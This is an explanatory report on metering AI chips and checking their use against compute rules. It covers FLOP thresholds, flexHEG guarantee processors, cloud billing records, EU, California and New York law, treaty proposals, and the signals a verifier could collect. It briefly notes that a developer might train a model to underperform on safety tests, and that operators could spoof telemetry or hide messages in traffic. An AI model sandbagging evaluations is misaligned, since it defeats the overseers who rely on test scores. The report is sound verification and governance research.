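# Metering AI Chips and Checking Their Use Against Rules

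## AI chips, usage meters and rule checks

Metering AI chips means recording how much computation they do, or what kind. A rule check compares that record with a limit, which might come from a regulator, a treaty or a developer's own promise. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for governing AI through its hardware: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and arithmetic, unlike an algorithm, comes in countable units. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that developers cannot do without computing power and will probably need more as their systems become more capable. Most work on the subject still consists of designs, small experiments and debate about who would trust the results.

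### Chips, clusters and operations

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, which multiply large grids of numbers and add up the results. Nvidia's A100 and H100 and Google's TPUs are accelerators. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, distinguishes them from gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 by the speed of the links between chips. Those links matter because no single chip can train a leading model. A cluster connects hundreds or thousands of accelerators on a fast network. Together, the chips compute a small adjustment to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), exchange results and repeat the process thousands or millions of times over weeks or months.

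That process is called training. Inference, which is running the model to produce outputs, needs far less traffic between chips, so a finished model can run on hardware that could not have trained it. Shavit's proposal focuses on training partly for this reason. Anyone can copy a model's weights undetected, and enforcing rules on their later use at the hardware level would mean policing people's own computers, which Shavit considers ethically unacceptable.

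Two units that look alike measure different things. FLOP counts floating-point operations, the individual multiplications and additions, and so measures an amount of work. FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip does that work. A chip's peak rate depends on the number format: Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, list peaks for the A100 that run from 19.5 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers on its general-purpose cores to 624 trillion with 8-bit integers on its matrix units, a 32-fold range on one piece of silicon. Real jobs fall short of the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a job achieves. For a steady job, then:

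total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a developer has 20,000 H100-class chips and promises to train no model with more than 10^26 FLOP. (A US executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at the same figure; the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.) An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit formats common in training, so the cluster peaks at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, the cluster performs 8 × 10^18 FLOP every second and reaches 10^26 in about 145 days. Even at an unattainable 100 per cent, it would need 58 days.

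So the developer could break its promise well within a year, and a count of the cluster's total work would not show whether it had. Twelve months at 40 per cent come to about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That total could come from training one forbidden model, training three permitted ones of 8 × 10^25 FLOP each, or answering customers' questions for a year. A total below 10^26 would show that the developer had kept its promise, provided that no model also used chips elsewhere. If the total is higher, the verifier has to find out how the operations were divided among models.

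The developer's site would draw around 20 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate 10 megawatts of power with about 10,000 H100s and consider satellite surveillance reliable above that size. Outsiders could therefore find the site easily, but they might still not know what it was computing.

### Keeping a record, certifying it, restricting the chip

A usage meter is any hardware, firmware or software that records how much, or in what way, an accelerator is used. The chip's operator can keep this record itself. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computing in a database, measured in GPU-hours (one chip in use for one hour), label each job as research, customer service and so on, and publish each category's share of the total. In their illustrative example, research on new capabilities takes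 66 per cent of a company's computing before a slowdown and 20 per cent during one. Such a log would cost little and could start soon, but its value depends on companies filling it in honestly. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version could not verify a slowdown if companies were under pressure to cheat, and that further auditing measures could bring the error down to about 6 per cent.

Certifying compliance is more demanding, because someone who distrusts the operator has to be able to check the claim. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of certifying that a developer trained a certain model with less than some number of FLOP, while keeping the exact figure private. The developer with 20,000 chips could use such a certificate to show a regulator or a rival that no model had passed 10^26 FLOP in training, without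 disclosing how large its models were or how it built them. The usual method is attestation, in which the device signs a statement about its identity, software or use. That statement is reliable only if the owner cannot extract the signing key or feed the device false readings.

Restriction goes further still by making the chip slow down or stop when its use breaks a rule or its periodic operating licence lapses. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats restriction separately from verification and reserves it for cases such as a smuggled chip or an owner who refuses a legally required check.

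Certification and automatic restriction face different practical and political obstacles. A certificate leaves the response to people, who can ask for an explanation before they act. If the meter miscounts, a developer under certification has to explain the error to its regulator, whereas automatic restriction would stop its training run. Ansari rates remote disablement of chips as technically in need of further research and politically speculative, since it would let a few chip-producing states shut off everyone else's computing. A government could reasonably accept certification and reject remote disablement.

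### Who has to believe the record

Shavit borrows two terms from cryptography. The prover operates the chips and claims to follow the rule, and the verifier needs evidence for the claim. Shavit assumes that the prover is a "covert adversary", who might gain by breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. A good chance of detection is therefore enough to deter it, and the system need not physically prevent violations. The assumption fails for anyone who does not mind exposure. Petrie and colleagues give this as a reason for optional enforcement on the chip, citing terrorist groups that are indifferent to punishment and powerful states that can resist it.

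How much evidence the verifier needs depends on who it is. A domestic regulator, backed by courts, can demand records, fine a company that falsifies them and prosecute the people responsible. If the developer rents its 20,000 chips, the regulator can also turn to the cloud company, which already records chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw for billing and fraud detection. The cloud company has its own legal exposure and usually little to gain from its customer's violation. Ansari rates such records as deployable now and as a strong fit for domestic rules. They do not cover chips that the developer owns and houses itself. The developer keeps the records for those chips, so the regulator has to rely on audits and inspections. The EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and Ansari finds that none of them has set up a technical means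 of checking those figures.

A cloud company's records lose most of their value as evidence when one state is checking a rival. The company answers to the government of the country where it operates, and a foreign verifier must consider that this government could have ordered the false entry. The verifier also cannot subpoena anyone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes assurances that states might want, such as that other countries release powerful models widely only after evaluating the risks to international security. An inspectorate that both sides trusted could provide such assurances while reporting only whether each side had complied. Petrie and colleagues think it extremely difficult to find or create a body that all major powers would trust in that role.

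Arms control offers some precedent for verification without a neutral inspector. Under the START treaties, as Shavit points out, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in exchange for the same assurance about American ones. But an inspector who looks closely enough at an AI cluster to judge a training run may also learn how to repeat it, and that leakage could speed up the race that an agreement was meant to slow. Proposals for trusted hardware address both problems by replacing the neutral inspector with the chip's own security components, which would process the sensitive details and release only the conclusion. The states would still have to trust an openly published design and the factories that build it, instead of an institution.

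### From weight snapshots to guarantee processors

Shavit set out the first detailed design in March 2023. Firmware on each accelerator would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, rather than count FLOP. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights, and inspectors would check that the declared training led to the snapshots. Since a large run leaves traces on many chips, inspectors would need to examine only a random sample. Governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could keep an undeclared stock. Shavit presented this more as a list of open problems than as a finished system, and conceded that owners already held hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features.

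In January 2024 two American research organisations, RAND and CNAS, applied the idea to existing products and to a more immediate worry, the export of chips to China. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND examined hardware mechanisms that could exempt chips from export controls. By Ansari's account, they noted that the H100 already contains counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses and power, to which a designer could add a licensed maximum. CNAS observed that much of the security technology was also in wide use. For example, iPhones block unauthorised applications, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The commercial versions lacked protection against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, which CNAS estimated leading firms could add in 18 months to four years.

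The next design, proposed in the August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), was a compliance processor that nobody could bypass, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without making the chip useless. Governments would be able to change its rules without replacing hardware. The first item on the memo's list of possible rules was a limit on the total FLOP of a training run. According to the memo, a concerted effort could demonstrate compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) developed the proposal in a longer interim report from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

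Three reports commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency followed in April 2025. Petrie and colleagues wrote the overview, a companion volume covered the engineering, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covered uses in international security. In the design at that time, a small, auditable guarantee processor sat beside the accelerator in a tamper-protected enclosure and monitored what went in and out.

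Between the 2024 memo and the 2025 overview, the best-known proposal for restricting chips became mainly a proposal for certifying what they do. The memo described chips that would check their own compliance with rules from a multilateral process. In the overview, verification is the core function, and the parties can choose whether to switch on enforcement. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that they widened the definition. According to Ansari, they had come to think that fully automatic checking on the device was unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as a violation of their sovereignty.

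### How far the hardware has come

By April 2026, Ansari had sorted 20 proposed hardware-level mechanisms into four grades of readiness. The grades follow the technology readiness levels that engineers use, which run from 1 for a concept to 9 for a proven system.

| Grade | Readiness level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Functional prototypes or production systems exist | Cloud companies' billing records |
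| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering, but no fundamental research | Checking a chip's location by software |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting FLOP on the chip; flexHEG |
| Speculative | 1 | A concept without a clear route to a product | Joint cryptographic approval of a training run by several parties |

On-chip metering gets the third grade even though the H100 already has counters. Nvidia built them for debugging, and software can reach them through firmware interfaces, so they are useful mainly when the chip's owner cooperates. Some months after the target date in the 2024 memo, Ansari found that nobody had fabricated the flexHEG design or tested it against physical attack.

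Ansari finds overall that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering, are the least mature, while those ready for use mainly serve domestic regulators. By Ansari's account, the CNAS report estimates 18 months to four years for development alone and another four years for enough of the new chips to enter service, a total of five and a half to eight years from the start of serious work. The maturity grades are one author's reading of published work, and a chip company or an intelligence agency may be further along than it has disclosed.

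Nothing made public since April changes the grade for on-chip metering. In November 2026 Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip's counters, and monitoring firmware that can attest to its own integrity, "do not yet exist", so they turned to power meters outside the chip. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, had already tried another approach, using experiments that infer how busy a chip is from the timing of test computations and the behaviour of its memory. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, reported for *TIME* in August that a small group of engineers is working on data-centre verification.

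Much of the interest in Washington is in where chips are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, over twenty times the number in the running example's cluster. It also describes growing support among policymakers for location checks. These checks would help find a diverted chip, but would not reveal whether a chip in its proper place was training a model beyond 10^26 FLOP.

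The lack of a trusted meter limits what a treaty could allow. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey from 1 December, David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, judges that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off. Better verification tools would let the data centres restart for permitted work.

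## Writing a rule that chip usage can decide

Before data centres could restart for permitted work, somebody would have to define permitted work, and a chip can apply only some definitions. A ban on models above 10^26 FLOP depends on a number that the hardware generates as it runs, but a ban on dangerous models depends on a judgement that nobody has reduced to a number. Many of the rules that governments might want fall between these two, and small changes of wording can determine whether a meter can help enforce them.

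### Four tests for a rule

Four questions show whether a usage meter could settle a case:

1. Can the chip observe the quantity?
2. Can someone add it up across chips and over time?
3. Does it separate permitted computation from forbidden computation?
4. Can anyone check it before the violation is complete?

Observing an accelerator can reveal only the chip's own operations, the contents of its memory and the data crossing its links, not contracts, prices or the customer's plans. The guarantee processor in the flexHEG design would monitor the data crossing the links and, according to Petrie and colleagues, some of the accelerator's internal state.

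Adding up causes trouble because the rule applies to a model rather than a chip, so the count has to include the work that every chip does on that model. Spread evenly over 20,000 chips, 10^26 FLOP comes to 5 × 10^21 per chip. Capping every chip at that amount would not enforce the developer's promise, since the developer could bring in another 20,000 chips. The developer could also divide the training into pieces that each stay below the cap. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this second weakness in their own proposal for caps in hardware. The cap would also stop chips that had done the same amount of work answering customers' questions.

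A quantity separates permitted from forbidden work if it differs between them. The cluster's total compute for the year does not, as the running example showed. The total for each model does, because the rule applies to that total. The people who choose the threshold have to judge separately whether training compute is a good guide to a model's danger.

Timing matters most when nobody can undo the violation. A running total gives some warning. At 40 per cent utilisation, the example cluster needs about two weeks to go from 9 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, long enough for an inspector to ask what the developer intends. A check after training may still deter a developer who fears exposure, but by the time it finds a violation, the model already exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty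 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours acting at the training stage partly because, once someone has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm, governments also have to control inference, which would take more invasive measures.

By these tests, the developer's promise needs more detail. A version that metering could check might read: "For every model whose weights the developer creates or changes, the operations that went into those weights, on any chips and counted from the weights' random starting values, total no more than 10^26." This wording covers rented chips and later rounds of training. Because it applies to every such model, the developer must also account for the rest of its capacity, including idle chips.

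### Eight possible rules

Most of the rules below come from Petrie and colleagues' list of what a guarantee processor might check. The inference quota extends their idea of signed records for inference jobs. The answers assume that every relevant chip has a working meter.

| Rule | Can the chip observe it? | Can someone add it up? | Does it separate permitted from forbidden? | Can anyone check it in time? |
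|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Yes: operations | Yes, if each record names the model | Yes | Yes: running total |
| Cap on cluster size | Yes: links and bandwidth | Yes, if the check covers every connected chip | Partly: size reveals little about the work | Yes: before work starts |
| Licence above a compute threshold | Yes: operations and a signed licence | As for the training cap | Yes for who needs a licence; people decide who deserves one | Yes |
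| Cap on training data | Yes: data read during training | Yes, given a convention for repeated data | Yes for quantity, poorly for content | Yes: running total |
| Evaluations at set intervals | Yes: the test and its score | Yes, with intervals set in FLOP | Yes for whether the test took place, no for whether the model is safe | At each test, not between tests |
| Ban on a training method above some size | Partly: from training records | Yes for size | Only if the method has a precise definition | Yes, if someone reviews the code first |
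| Deployment only on approved chips | Yes: where the weights go | Yes, if every chip that holds them keeps a log | Yes | Only if encryption begins during training |
| Quota on inference | Yes: operations or outputs | Yes, if every chip serving the model reports | Yes for volume, no for purpose | Yes: running total |

Scher and colleagues need a long definition for the cluster cap, even though it looks like the simplest rule because it concerns how chips are connected and not what they compute. Their draft would require monitoring for any set of chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, if the chips share a site, if the machines exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a job together over a network. The bandwidth figure exceeds what internet connections outside data centres can carry, so ordinary owners would not meet that condition.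 Three eight-chip servers in one building would require monitoring whatever they were computing, even a weather simulation.

That bluntness is acceptable because the cap supports a different rule, the draft treaty's ban on training at 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s running at their full rate take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, or five years at 40 per cent utilisation, so a small unmonitored cluster is a poor place to break the training limit. Petrie and colleagues similarly suggest that owners who can show that their chips run only in small clusters, with little bandwidth to the outside, might not have to show what the chips are doing.

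The guarantee processor could count the training data that enters a model much as it counts operations. It could also record a hash of each dataset (a short fingerprint that changes if the data change), so that a developer could later prove to an auditor which data it had used. Proving that it had not used some kind of data, such as virology papers, is harder. One solution, which Petrie and colleagues call naive, is to accept only datasets that have already been audited.

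A rule on evaluations could require a standard test after every 10^25 FLOP of training, or roughly every two weeks for the example cluster. The chip could refuse to continue if the developer skipped the test or the score crossed a set threshold. The hardware could hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the examiner, and Petrie and colleagues point to a prototype of this arrangement on existing secure processors. But a developer might train its model to underperform on the test. Petrie and colleagues call defending against this a very difficult open problem, and searching for signs of such training would be hard to reconcile with privacy. A meter can therefore show that a test took place more reliably than it can show that the score reflects the model's real ability.

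Banning specific training methods is difficult because methods change. Training records might reveal that a developer used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, but Petrie and colleagues doubt that this fact alone would be very useful. Scher and colleagues instead propose that developers use only techniques on an approved list for runs above 10^22 FLOP, and that inspectors read the training code before each run. Regulators would not have to foresee and define every dangerous technique, but developers would need permission to use any new technique, even a harmless one. Inspectors would decide whether a run complied, and the chips' compute count would only identify which runs they must examine.

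Enforcing a rule that a model be deployed only on approved chips relies more on encryption than on counting. A chip can encrypt the model's weights so that only one other named chip can decrypt them, and the chain of transfers shows everywhere the model has been. A single unencrypted copy outside the system would permanently defeat the rule, so the weights have to be encrypted before they first leave the chips that trained them.

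### Intent, safety and benefit

Some rules fail however good the meter is. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for flaws in a computer system. A company looking for holes to repair and a criminal looking for holes to exploit could run the same model on the same code, use the same number of operations and receive the same list. The difference arises later, when someone writes a patch or an attack. A ban on malicious use therefore fails the separation test, though inspections, financial records or a whistleblower might reveal the user's purpose.

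A requirement that models be "safe" fails for another reason. The chip holds the weights and runs the model during a test, but nobody has defined safety precisely enough for a processor to apply the definition when a developer is trying to get round it. This could change as researchers learn which properties make a model dangerous, and Petrie and colleagues say their proposal rests partly on that hope. Until then, people have to judge whether a model is safe. The developer could show its detailed records to an auditor in a controlled room, and the auditor would leave with only what they can remember. That protects secrets less well than a signed yes or no from the chip.

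Rules about who benefits also depend on events outside the hardware. A chip might confirm which customer's account submitted a job, but not whether that customer was acting for a sanctioned company or a foreign army. A drafter can sometimes substitute a rule about location. For instance, a state that wanted to show that its civilian models were not secretly running in weapons could restrict them to chips in known civilian data centres. The chips could certify compliance with that restriction, but they could not rule out an officer sending questions to the data centre and using the answers.

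Legal drafters can also use a number as a proxy for what they care about. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no meter could test for. Their draft then adds that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the draft's limits "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence, so a prosecutor would have to prove only that the developer exceeded the limits. However, the presumption covers people with innocent aims and misses anyone who reaches a dangerous result within the limits.

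### Why the flexHEG authors gave up full automation

In David "davidad" Dalrymple's original vision for flexHEG, the device would make every decision. Each chip would carry rules that several states had agreed on, apply them without software errors and withstand any physical attack. It would not need to report to anybody, and no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The rules would also restrict later updates, so that none could require chips to report.

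Petrie and colleagues, with Dalrymple among them, concluded that at least the first versions could not work like this. If a chip cannot recognise malicious intent or measure safety, someone else has to judge using information from the chip, which already sacrifices some privacy. The vision also requires everyone to trust that the checks, the updates and the tamper protection are all essentially flawless, and nobody could justify such trust in a device without a long record of use. Inspectors would therefore have to look at some of the chips from time to time, which reduces privacy further. To find the chips, they would need a register of owners and locations, which the original vision was supposed to make unnecessary.

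To restrict future rules, designers would again have to define vague terms, such as "backdoor" and "phoning home" (reporting to an authority), in a formal language. They would then have to enforce the definitions in a firmware layer that nobody could ever correct. The language would have to be general enough to cover rules nobody had yet thought of and simple enough to reason about. Even if engineers managed this, the governments with power over the rules might decline to limit their own power.

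The revised design keeps the open specification, the updates and the principle that basic functions should not depend on contact with an authority. Petrie and colleagues now think the best way to preserve the spirit of the original is for the chip to produce evidence and have no mechanism for forced updates. Owners might also bind their own chips to a rule for a fixed period. The chip then handles the parts of a rule that someone can count and people handle the rest, which suits the four tests.

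### Thresholds in present law

Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide who has duties, and none caps training. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which depends on whether they have "high impact capabilities". That phrase would fail the tests on its own, so the law presumes a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can also designate a model on other criteria, so a model below the threshold may still face the extra obligations.

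The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the EU amended the law in 2026. The version at artificialintelligenceact.eu still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, because the figure dates from 2023 and tens of models would soon pass it, but that the Commission had not committed to one. Each of the three permitted models in the running example uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times the EU threshold.

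The compute threshold has been enforceable since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The process still starts with the provider's own calculation. Under Article 52 of the Act, the provider notifies the Commission that its model has met the condition or will meet it.

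California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting both integer and floating-point arithmetic and including later fine-tuning by the developer. New York's RAISE Act originally used the same 10^26 threshold but also required more than $100 million in computing costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopts California's definition of the models covered. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, they take effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's Department of Financial Services will handle rulemaking and enforcement.

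Chip usage alone could not settle every test in either state's law. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that New York replaced the cost condition with a test of $500 million in revenue, which has to be checked in a company's accounts. The law firm Davis Polk describes two tiers, with the heaviest obligations on "large frontier developers". Developers themselves file the disclosures, publish the risk documents and report safety incidents. As in the EU, no independent meter supplies the training compute figure.

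Self-reporting is easier to defend when crossing a compute threshold triggers obligations than when crossing it is banned. A company that admits to passing 10^26 operations in California takes on paperwork and scrutiny but keeps its model. Under a ban, it would lose the model by admitting the same thing, so it would be much more tempted to understate its compute use.

Thresholds do have a privacy advantage, because a check can report only yes or no. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) argues that on-chip checks should collect only limited facts, such as whether training has passed a compute threshold, and should not collect the training data. The article also gives the EU threshold, a total of 10^25 operations, in operations per second, an error that someone drafting a rule could easily make. Reaching 10^25 operations per second would take ten billion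 H100s running at full speed.

### Thresholds in proposed agreements

Treaty proposals use the same unit for much stricter rules. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upwards. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use compute as a proxy. They set the ban threshold slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, which they put at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, to leave a margin for more efficient methods. Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. By their count, 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many with weights that anyone can download. A treaty could not recall downloaded copies, but it might prevent large modifications to them.

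Al Ramiah and colleagues also prefer compute to evaluations as the trigger, because tests for known dangers miss unknown ones. They would still use broad tests of ability to recalibrate the threshold, lowering it when a model reaches a given level of ability with less computation than earlier models needed. Their example of an initial ceiling is 10^25 FLOP, above which closer scrutiny would begin. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, and Barten list the same figure as a prohibition. A real treaty would have to specify whether exceeding the figure is banned or leads to closer scrutiny.

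Koopmanschap and Barten compare these two proposals with *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, both from 2025. The latter two would require a licence for training above 10^25 FLOP and ban it above 10^27. The last column below gives the time the example cluster would need to reach each figure at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Law or proposal | Training FLOP | Consequence above it | Time for 20,000 H100s |
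|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | 21 minutes |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban | 35 hours |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | 14 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Ceiling | 14 days |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^25 | Licence | 14 days |
| California; New York from 2027 | 10^26 | Disclosure and incident reports | 145 days |
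| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 | Ban | 4 years |

Earlier proposals widen the range further. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists a threshold of 10^21 FLOP, proposed by Miotti and Akash Wasil, and others of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25. Miotti has thus co-written proposals whose thresholds differ by a factor of a million. Because there is so little agreement on where danger begins, the choice of threshold depends a good deal on how much present-day AI the drafters are willing to give up.

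Limits on processing speed can matter as much as limits on total computation, because they determine how long inspectors have to react. Miotti and colleagues would ban speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s, and Aguirre above 10^20. At full use, a cluster at Miotti's limit would take more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one at Aguirre's less than four months. The developer with 20,000 chips could keep its promise of 10^26 FLOP and still break Miotti's rule, because its cluster peaks at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

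The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also leaves a gap, despite its precise limits. The limits apply to a training run, and the articles on definitions and training do not state that successive runs on the same model count together. Read literally, they would let a developer put an existing model through several rounds of further training, each just under 10^23 FLOP. The EU's wording, "cumulative amount of computation", avoids this. Inspectors would probably notice anyway, because every run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Beforehand, the state concerned must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The estimate comes from the side that wants to train the model, but the inspectors can check it against the code before the run begins.

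## Choosing what to measure and where to put the meter

Once an approved training run has begun, inspectors need a measurement to compare with the developer's estimate. They can take several kinds from the chips and the buildings that house them. But measurements that reveal a lot about a computation usually expose the developer's secrets too, and the easiest ones to collect usually pass through software the developer controls.

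### Seven signals

| Signal | What it reveals | How someone could falsify it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours and billing records | How many chips a customer had, and for how long | A customer hardly can; the company that keeps the records can | Who rents how much |
| Clock cycles | How long the chip was active | By changing the number on its way to the verifier | Little beyond working hours |
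| Performance counters | How busy each part of the chip was | By inventing readings or replaying old ones | The type and rhythm of the work |
| Instructions sent to the chip | Which operations the developer requested | By altering the chip so that it does something else | Training code and methods |
| Memory contents | The model's weights and intermediate results | By feeding the meter other data | Nearly everything |
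| Network traffic | How chips share a job | By hiding messages in timing or spare data fields | Model data and users' prompts, unless the meter keeps only hashes |
| Power draw | How hard the chip works, and in what rhythm | By reshaping the work or tampering with the probe | Possibly the model's design |

Cloud companies already keep the most basic of these records, which chips each customer rented and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) draws on interviews with six providers and published privacy policies to find out what else they hold. A customer can give a false name or address, but would find it very hard or impossible to alter the rental record. That record is enough to calculate the most computation any single job could have used. A customer that rented 20,000 H100s for 20 days could have performed at most 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit formats, or about twice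 that in 8-bit, so the bill alone would show that it had not reached 10^26 FLOP on those chips.

Providers also record network traffic across a cluster, and some record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. By design, they do not normally see the customer's code, data or training settings. Governments can demand the data that providers do hold. Heim and colleagues cite US orders in 2022 that covered at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and warn that such powers could make providers less competitive abroad. They suggest measures such as whistleblower schemes for developers that run their own data centres.

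A clock cycle is one beat of the signal that paces a chip's circuits. With a clock near 2 GHz and a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, an H100 can perform about half a million operations per cycle, so a count of active cycles also sets a ceiling on the chip's work. This ceiling is lower than the one from chip-hours if the chip has spent time idle or running slowly. The count is hard to interpret, though, because clock speed varies with workload. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, compared two cycle-based measures of how busy a chip was with the results from Nvidia's detailed profiling tool. The raw values were off by 28 and 9 percentage points on average, and correcting for clock speed cut the errors to about 2 and 1.

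Performance counters keep running totals of events on the chip. Ansari reports that RAND's list of counters for the H100 covers instructions executed and traffic over the chip's links as well as operations. But the interface that Wassermann and colleagues used converts such totals to percentages, such as how heavily the chip used each number format, and doesn't release the raw counts. A meter built on it would therefore have to reconstruct a FLOP total. The interface needs at least 100 milliseconds between samples, but the counters run continuously, so they include any burst of work in between.

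Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collect nine readings from a chip once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, without measurably slowing it. They contrast this with an earlier system that read detailed counters through a profiler and added 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to running time, far too much for continuous metering. The nine readings contain no weights, training data or settings. However, the operator's own software collects them, and Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that this software could invent values or replay readings from an authorised job while a hidden one runs. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that some hardware mechanism prevents the owner from doing either.

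Instructions and memory are closer to the computation itself. The server's main processor sends the accelerator small programs, or kernels, and a log of them shows which operations the developer requested. In *Part II*, the engineering volume of the flexHEG reports, Petrie and Aarne (2025) note that such a log is useful only if the verifier trusts the accelerator to execute what it receives. The log would also reveal the developer's methods. A copy of the chip's memory would let an auditor check claims about the model's architecture, but it would also give the auditor the model. A meter that took memory snapshots, as in Shavit's design, could limit this exposure by storing only their hashes and leaving the snapshots with the developer until an audit. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read an accelerator's memory directly, though a sophisticated owner might be able to feed such a device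 false data.

A single chip in a large training run seems to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, so the traffic between chips can be better evidence of what the cluster is doing. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that knowing which chips are connected helps a verifier check claims about the amount of computation in a run. But the raw traffic is highly sensitive. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a gateway on every line into and out of a data centre, which would send the verifier only hashes of the traffic. The verifier could later pick any hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would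 have a 96 per cent chance of catching it.

The operator might try to hide messages in the timing of data packets or in unused parts of their headers, so the gateway would rewrite both. The operator, in turn, could watch the verifier's line through an optical splitter to confirm that only hashes were leaving. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway is meant to stop the operator from getting a secretly trained model out of the building unnoticed. It would not measure computation inside, so the training run itself could still take place.

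Power draw is the only signal that a verifier can measure at the chip with its own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and took ten million samples a second. Most of the useful pattern was below 20 kHz, and keeping only one sample in 256 hardly affected their results, so a much slower instrument might be enough. Their probe detects changes in current but not its steady level, so it can help identify a job by those changes, but another meter would have to measure total energy. Data centres already have such meters for the whole site.

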